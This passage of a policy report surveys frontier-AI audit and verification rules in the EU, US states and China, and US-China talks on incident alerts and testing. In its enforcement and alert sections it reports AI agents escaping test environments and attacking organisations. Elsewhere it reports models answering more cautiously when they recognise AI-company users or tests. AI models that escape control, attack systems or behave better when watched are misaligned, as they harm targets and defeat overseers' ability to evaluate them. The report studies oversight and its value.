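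3. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer also risks a fine if it refuses access or supplies misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

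### Agents that left their test environments

The Commission's first test of these powers concerns the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiries in October. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said its requests for information covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

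In December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so the companies can argue that the Act's duties had not yet begun.

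Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act also excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, although it is unclear whether this exclusion covers an agent that got out of a simulation it was supposed to stay in. Much may depend on whether the models were already on sale, because a developer has to keep assessing a model's risks after its release.

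If the exemption applies to these tests, the EU's rules will not cover much of how companies use models internally before release, which is what METR and Apollo Research most want outsiders to examine.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain in it how they use third parties to assess those risks. With each new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an audit, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

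The law's approach is to trust companies to design their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims, according to a Carnegie Endowment team that included Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*. So far, the trust is easier to find in the law than the verification. The team concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. (Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

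New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows SB 53 closely and applies from January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires disclosure but not an audit. The main practical difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which Levi and colleagues note is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has similar disclosure rules and adds a yearly audit. The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the law's risk management requirements, including whether it followed its own published framework. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority.

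The law does not require the auditor to test a model. It gives the auditor access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but does not mention interviews or access to the models. An auditor could argue, as Chiodo does, that access to staff is necessary too. To protect its secrets, the company may make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything.

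Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The company chooses the redactions, though it must describe and justify them where it safely can. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, told Krywko that redactions in Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her point applies to redactions in audit reports too, especially if the officials who enforce the law can't see the redacted passages.

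A company can still release a model after an unfavourable report. The auditor must explain any material departures from the rules and may recommend improvements. The attorney general can then sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU could fine it 3%.

A company can violate the Illinois law by breaking its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. The law limits this by requiring every framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of third parties. But the company still sets the thresholds, so a weak framework could pass the audit.

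The rules on independence will also need interpretation. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, but the law does not define "financial interest". California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A court might have to decide whether free access like this, or Accenture's heavy use of Claude, disqualifies an auditor.

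After Anthropic and others raised concerns, lawmakers clarified what qualifications auditors need, what the audit must cover and how secrets will be protected, according to the local news site Rewind 93.5. These changes may have made the audit more workable, but Anthropic, one of the companies that auditors will examine, helped to shape them.

Unlike the EU's rules, the Illinois law expressly covers internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But they might not have had to report the summer's breaches, because a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A hack that did less harm would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls,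 in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

### Licensed assessors and federal plans

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported.

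Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to engage an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit before it builds or releases a system. SB 813 therefore requires neither an audit nor disclosure of one. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives a different impression, that developers must now hire independent auditors.

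By January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. It has to consider whether each applicant has enough technical expertise and is free of control by the company it would assess. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the fees don't depend on the findings. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety.

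In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the state's standards would be relevant evidence but would not decide the case. Companies would therefore have a reason to volunteer for audits, but would not get the broad legal protection that Brundage and colleagues warned against.

The federal government has no comparable law for developers. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence budget act requires the Department of Defense to assess its own major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The section does not require companies to let outsiders test their models. The White House agreement on hiring auditors and the government's tests of hacking abilities are both voluntary.

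One proposal would set up a private testing body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the proposal's supporters have not settled who would pay for the body, or whether it would have guaranteed access to models or need each company's permission. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, whose audits depend on prerequisites that are missing from it.

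### Testing before launch in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. The rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

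TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, describes the test. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of these. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

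In China, a company can test its service itself or hire an assessor. It submits the results with its filing, and officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, try the service through a test account. They can block the launch, and later order the company to correct or suspend the service. The regulator publishes a list of approved services but not their test results. China does not require companies to get an independent audit or to disclose one, but its officials, unlike American state officials, routinely test models before release.

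These tests are much better suited to controlling ordinary content than to detecting rare, extreme dangers. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. TC260-003 also tells providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it includes no test for these abilities. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese authorities released in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the spread of weapons knowledge, but it is guidance, not law. The frontier risk framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is also voluntary.

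### The rules compared

| Rule | Who tests | What access | What is published | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (neither audit nor disclosure) | Developer; the AI Office if it chooses | The AI Office can demand access to the model and source code | No test results by default | Orders to reduce risks, restriction or withdrawal, fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice (outside evaluation, with exceptions) | Developer and independent evaluators | Internal activity, reasoning, version with fewest safeguards | A summary where necessary; fuller report to the AI Office | Developer reduces the risk or holds back the model; the AI Office can use its powers under the Act |
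| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (disclosure) | Developer; outsiders if invited | Whatever the developer grants | Summary of risk assessments and outsiders' involvement | Developer follows its own framework; the state can seek penalties for violations |
| Illinois Act, audit from 2028 (audit and disclosure) | Developer tests models; auditor checks compliance | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | Audit summary and redacted report | Recommendations; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
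| California SB 813 (neither) | A designated IVO if the developer hires one | Terms agreed with the developer | IVO's methods, in a yearly report to the state | No automatic consequence |
| Chinese rules for public services (neither) | Developer or hired assessor, then officials | Filing documents and a test account | List of approved services | Refusal, correction or suspension |

Only the EU's Code provides for private outsiders to test a frontier model with deep access, and only for companies that sign it. The Illinois audit is better for checking whether a company kept its promises. A developer subject to both would undergo outside model tests and a separate audit of its conduct, but neither law requires the testers and auditors to share their findings with each other.

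### Links to expert dialogues

None of these texts cites an IDAIS statement as the reason for a rule, which would be the strongest kind of documented link. The EU's Code has a documented link through Bengio, who co-founded IDAIS and chaired one of the working groups that wrote the Code's safety chapter. But that group dealt with technical ways to reduce risk, while others led the work on risk assessment and governance. The Code's duty to use outside evaluators resembles the audits that IDAIS called for in Oxford and Venice, but Bengio's role does not show that the duty came from IDAIS. The AI Act itself has only a resemblance to what IDAIS called for, with no documented link.

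Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers trace the approach of California's SB 53 to the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by a group of experts that the governor had convened. The California State Senate also credits that group with a recommendation behind SB 813. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) attributes an earlier draft of that bill to an organisation called Fathom. These were domestic efforts, so their link to the international dialogues is again one of resemblance.

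The New York and Illinois laws draw on California's law, which links them indirectly to California's expert group. They also resemble IDAIS proposals, including in the Illinois audit, but this resemblance does not show that IDAIS influenced them.

The Beijing red lines can't have been the source for China's TC260-003, which came out shortly before the Beijing meeting in March 2024. The document still looks like a closer match to the red lines, because its warnings about deception, self-replication and weapons also appear among them. The Chinese filing rules predate even the first IDAIS meeting.

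### The case against compulsory audits

Opponents argue that a legal requirement would come too early. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

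In August, the evaluation group Transluce found that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer revealed that they had recognised the person. An auditor could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

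The Illinois law avoids much of this problem because it sets no test or passing score. It lets companies update their frameworks and requires auditors to check whether the companies followed them. As a result, a favourable audit provides little evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

Another objection is cost and duplication. The Trump administration strongly opposed any state law regulating AI developers, and each new state law adds to what companies must track. But the Illinois duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost at most $600,000, which is less than 0.12% of such a developer's revenue.

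Lawmakers have also tried to limit duplication. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead of its own rules if the federal version requires equivalent audits and incident reports. The voluntary White House agreement does not appear to qualify. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would recognise companies that agree to be bound by the EU's Code.

Supporters reply that disclosure without an audit leaves the public relying on the company's own account. Tech Policy Press compares AI audits with medicine, where US regulators require clinical trials before a company can sell a drug. The comparison is imperfect, because drug companies usually run or pay for their own trials, and government reviewers then examine the data. It supports checks by a regulator with access to the evidence, as in the EU, at least as much as it supports audits by private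 firms.

The shortage of auditors and agreed standards is a stronger practical objection, and the delay until 2028 only partly addresses it. California must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois audit requirement begins. Illinois developers could use those criteria to choose an auditor, but if California publishes them only at the deadline, the first auditors may have to start work without them.

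## Verification in official talks between governments

The European Commission can demand access to an American company's model because the company wants to sell it in Europe. No government has that leverage over a model that a foreign company uses only at home. To check how a rival country tests such a model, a government has to negotiate for the rival's consent.

### Promises at four summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU agreed that companies building the most capable systems have an especially strong responsibility to test them. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

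In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, and not to develop or release a model if the company couldn't keep severe risks within the framework's limits. Their only promise about outside checks was to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that China did not join the governments' statement in Seoul, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the company commitments. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 came from a Chinese company.

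Testing received less attention at later summits. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, which acknowledged the earlier voluntary commitments but added none on testing. In Delhi a year later, leading companies promised to share statistics about how people use AI and to improve their testing in more languages. Better multilingual tests would address a weakness that the government institutes found in their joint exercises, but the companies would still be testing their own models.

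The British and American institutes have done the most to carry out the government testing promised at Bletchley, but they have no comparable arrangement with Chinese companies.

### The United States and China in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the China specialist Ryan Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* mainly blames the staffing, because the generalist diplomats and security officials who ran the talks had no technical expertise in frontier models or authority over them. Later in 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the formal talks on AI did not continue.

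US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to restart official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's announcement gave no agenda, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as terrorists. China's ambassador in Washington wanted the two countries to "check brakes before setting off", which suggested a broader interest in safety.

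On 20 September, Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Bessent did not explain how this would work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the officials kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion.

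Trump and Xi then met in Washington. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). The two countries therefore agreed to communicate about AI, but not on rules for developing or testing it.

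Testing appeared on the American agenda on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that the United States and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China has not publicly confirmed this. Its foreign ministry said only that the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentioned the dialogue but left out the exchange on testing. That may have been an editor's choice, so it is weak evidence that China objects.

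When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an understanding about military AI that Bessent announced the next day. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then referred only to "major" military actions. The narrower version would exclude many uses of AI in war. Either version would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer weighed an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it.

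In the remarks AsiaOne quotes, Bessent did not report any progress on exchanging test methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even if the exchange goes ahead, it will not amount to verification. American officials might learn how Chinese testers draw out a model's hacking ability, and use the method to improve their own tests. But they would still not know whether a Chinese company had used that method on its latest model, reported every result, or released the same model it tested.

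### What an incident alert can prove

Both countries have reasons to want an alert system. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have escaped their tests, and so has Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If an escaped agent attacked a foreign power grid, the victims might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the other government.

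Suppose this happens, and the victim's government initially thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. The other government sends an alert calling it an accident. If it was an accident, there is a 90% chance that the government would send this alert. If it was an attack, there is a probability f that the government would send the same alert as a cover story. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it was an accident is now

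0.9 / (0.9 + f).

| Chance that an attacker would send a false alert (f) | Chance of an accident after an alert |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 45% | 67% |
| 5% | 95% |

These invented figures illustrate what verification would add. If an attacker would be just as likely to send the alert, receiving it changes nothing. If the alert had to come with records of the agent's actions that are very hard to forge, an attacker could rarely send a convincing false one, so a real alert would be much more reassuring.

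Neither government has announced such a requirement or publicly specified who would staff the channel or which incidents they would have to report. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the system would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Sun thinks the proposal is useful because it relies on shared vulnerability and does not require the two countries to trust each other first.

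The United States and China have a poor record of using such channels. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call China's defence minister on a line meant for crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, gives this example in the newsletter ChinaTalk. He also describes a 2015 agreement in which the two governments promised not to steal business secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their own companies. The agreement soon broke down, and nobody could enforce it because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. AI agreements will be easier to verify if they cover actions that leave records, such as a company running a test.

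### What the two countries could agree on

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 American and Chinese documents, including laws, government policies and companies' papers about their models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line and labelled passages by the risk or type of governance discussed. Two of them independently rated how far the countries' positions overlapped, and settled disagreements by discussion.

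They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The overlap was strong on the need to give users information about AI systems, and there was also some on making systems reliable. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important American ones was a Biden executive order that Trump later revoked. About twice as many documents were Chinese as American. The lead author also works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings and so has an interest in finding that dialogue could succeed.

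Governments can also use similar wording while pursuing different aims. Kimmel warns that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting China's technology from foreigners. Governments that agree on transparency may still disagree about who can check the information. A government could require companies to publish more while refusing to let any outsider verify it.

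Kimmel polled 13 people before the September summit. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Barack Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six work on Track II talks or AI safety. Each person rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, once for how likely official talks were to make meaningful progress and once for how important the topic was for reducing serious risks.

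Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress. One was nuclear risk, and the other was using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined the ratings for feasibility and value, four topics did best:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
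- controls on models to prevent biological misuse
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The first three concern dangers that both governments want to keep away from third parties and that experts can discuss in technical terms. They would also suit shared tests.

The poll usefully records experienced people's views, but it is too small for precise rankings. If one of the seven officials changed a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by about 0.3. Kimmel found the participants mainly through professional contacts, and the panel of negotiators included no Chinese officials. Some of the poll's topics came from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, so the two sources are not fully independent.

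In the 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation, which supports the call from IDAIS in Venice for countries to develop verification methods together. Sharing dangerous-capability tests is riskier, since a good test of whether a model can design a pathogen may contain expert knowledge about pathogens.

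Another 2025 study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, examines how states could check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each approach missed a violation half the time and their failures were independent, all six would miss it about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). However, a government that controls the data centre, the devices and the staff could defeat several approaches at once. Many of the technologies also still have to be built or tested against determined cheating.

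The possible forms of cooperation differ in how much each government would still have to take on trust.

| Form of cooperation | What a government would learn | What it would have to take on trust | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | The other side's account of an incident | That the account is true and complete | Agreed in September, without published thresholds |
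| Exchange of test methods | How the other side tests models | That it uses those methods and reports the results | Expected by the US, not publicly confirmed by China |
| Tests of each other's open models | Its own results on a released model | Any claims about closed or internal models | Possible without an agreement |
| Secure tests of closed models | Its own results without seeing the weights | That companies have no other, more dangerous models | Tried between companies and outside evaluators |
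| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Whether declared computing matches actual use | That no unregistered chips exist | Mostly research |

### Proof before trust

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026) of Tsinghua University argues that the two countries should build ways to verify safety without waiting for trust. Dong points to Cold War arms control, in which seismic sensors, satellites and inspections made each side less dependent on the other's word. For AI, Dong proposes that third parties run repeatable tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography would let outsiders check these claims without seeing the model's weights.

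The Cold War comparison supports Dong's view that rivals can verify an agreement while distrusting each other, but AI verification needs more cooperation from the country under inspection. A seismic sensor can detect a large nuclear explosion from another country, and a satellite can count missile silos. A satellite can also find a data centre, but it can't detect what the computers inside are training. Dong accepts that arms control is only a limited guide, because AI models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. Dong therefore wants verification to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

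Joint design matters to other Chinese experts too. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging evaluation methods and reports of safety incidents, but wrote in May that China would not accept reviews "defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, recommended technical exchanges on safety evaluation and considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic. Dong complains that American institutions largely write the standards for American models, and that access to Anthropic's Mythos depended more on political alliances than on safety records. These experts, who do not speak for the Chinese government, object mainly to US control of the checks and are open to shared testing.

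The Chinese government may be more cautious. Chatham House thinks China can't accept outside access to model weights and training processes, which would rule out much of what auditors want. Kimmel also thinks China hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control requires, and may regard proposed limits as an attempt to contain it. China is building up its nuclear forces instead of negotiating from a weaker position, and Kimmel considers this the closest parallel to its behaviour on AI. If Kimmel is right, better privacy for inspected companies would not be enough, because China might object to the limits themselves.

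Reciprocity would be difficult for the United States as well. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so American testers can examine those models without asking, but Chinese testers would need permission to examine the leading American models, which are closed. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. After that accusation, which China called groundless, an American company might suspect that a Chinese evaluator's questions were an attempt to copy its model.

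A secure test with a fixed number of questions would reduce that risk, because distillation usually needs far more answers than a test of 1,000 questions would provide. But it would be less thorough, because evaluators couldn't follow up on strange answers. The two governments would have to agree on how much thoroughness to give up for secrecy.

### Who would run the checks

Asia Society finds that neither government has an institution ready to do this work. Different bodies handle model evaluation, national security, industrial policy, diplomacy and access to top leaders. Asia Society calls the result an "expertise-authority gap": people who know how to test frontier models often can't make decisions about them, and those in power often lack the technical skills.

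In the United States, the Commerce Department's AI centre has the most expertise in testing frontier models, but it can't stop a release. Bessent leads the talks and is close to Trump, but he has a small staff and the Treasury has little experience with AI. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, in a Top Secret setting. That experience would be valuable in talks about weapons, but the secrecy would make it hard to show China the tests.

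An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it. Asia Society sees this as the start of a classified process for evaluating hacking abilities. Brookings points out that the order does not directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the access beyond identifying which models it covers. In any case, a classified benchmark would be a poor basis for an exchange with China, because Chinese experts could not repeat it.

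Asia Society concludes that China still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI risks. The country's internet regulator can block a public AI service, but most of the tests it requires concern ordinary content. The China AI Safety and Development Association brings together technical experts but lacks the regulator's powers.

These gaps matter much less for a first exchange of methods than for verification, because experts can compare tests without the power to enforce the results. If Chinese evaluators found a dangerous ability in an American model, an office in Washington would have to understand the finding, decide whether it was correct and be able to require a response. China would need an equivalent office for findings about its own models.

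Asia Society expects the two countries to spend at least a year or two building layers of technical talks, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. It suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be easier to start with than hacking, a sensitive subject because of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure and American concern about intellectual property theft. The former officials in Kimmel's poll also rated cooperation on nuclear risk as feasible. The people who build the models would also need a role. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert proposal left out private companies.

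### The UN dialogue and the deadline for red lines

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN member states. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of its four themes, but the meeting did not create a way for states to check one another's AI systems. Some participants at a later Brookings forum found the discussion abstract, while others welcomed the chance for poorer countries to influence global rules.

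Before the meeting, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills and infrastructure to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. The two priorities overlap on testing, because a country without trained evaluators has to rely on someone else's judgement about a model.

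Experts speaking anonymously at the Brookings forum on 23 July generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed in addition to the government institutes. UN members have not adopted this view. The UN dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 and currently has no mandate to meet after that.

China is also building international testing arrangements. During the same week in Geneva, the government-affiliated think tank CAICT launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool benchmarks and evaluation resources. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The government testing network that Britain coordinates does not include China. Unless the groups compare methods, a company could face two sets of tests, with neither group accepting the other's results.

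The more ambitious Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines that are operational and backed by robust enforcement. Three non-profit and academic groups, including Stuart Russell's research centre, launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The organisers proposed that a treaty should list clear prohibitions, include verification that auditors can check, and create an independent body to oversee it.

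By 5 December 2026, governments had not announced such an agreement. The understanding between the United States and China about military AI resembles a red line, but Bessent described no means of enforcing or verifying it. The Call's deadline was probably too ambitious for a treaty that includes verification. Governments would have to turn general prohibitions into testable rules, and the methods for checking those rules between rivals are still mostly experimental. A deadline can help governments write the rules sooner, but it can't guarantee that research on verification will succeed.

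### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the beneficial use of AI.

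The G20 is a promising place to discuss independent checks because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus and can't force its members to comply, and in November Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation. The easiest way to get American support would be to leave "independent checks" vague or let companies choose their own checkers, but neither would give a rival government much reason to believe the results.

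A more useful compact would specify who may carry out a check, what they may see and what happens when they find a problem. For example, members could agree that a qualified outsider must repeat a sample of a developer's tests for biological weapons risks before a model is released. The developer could keep the questions and answers secret, while each government received a signed account of how the outsider ran the tests and whether the results matched the developer's. Governments would still have to accept one another's evaluators, but they could try this on a few models before negotiating anything broader.

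Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September. Britain may therefore ask other countries to accept independent checks before its own law requires them. Waiting could prevent British rules from conflicting with a later agreement, but requiring the checks at home first would let Britain test whether they work and make its proposal more credible.
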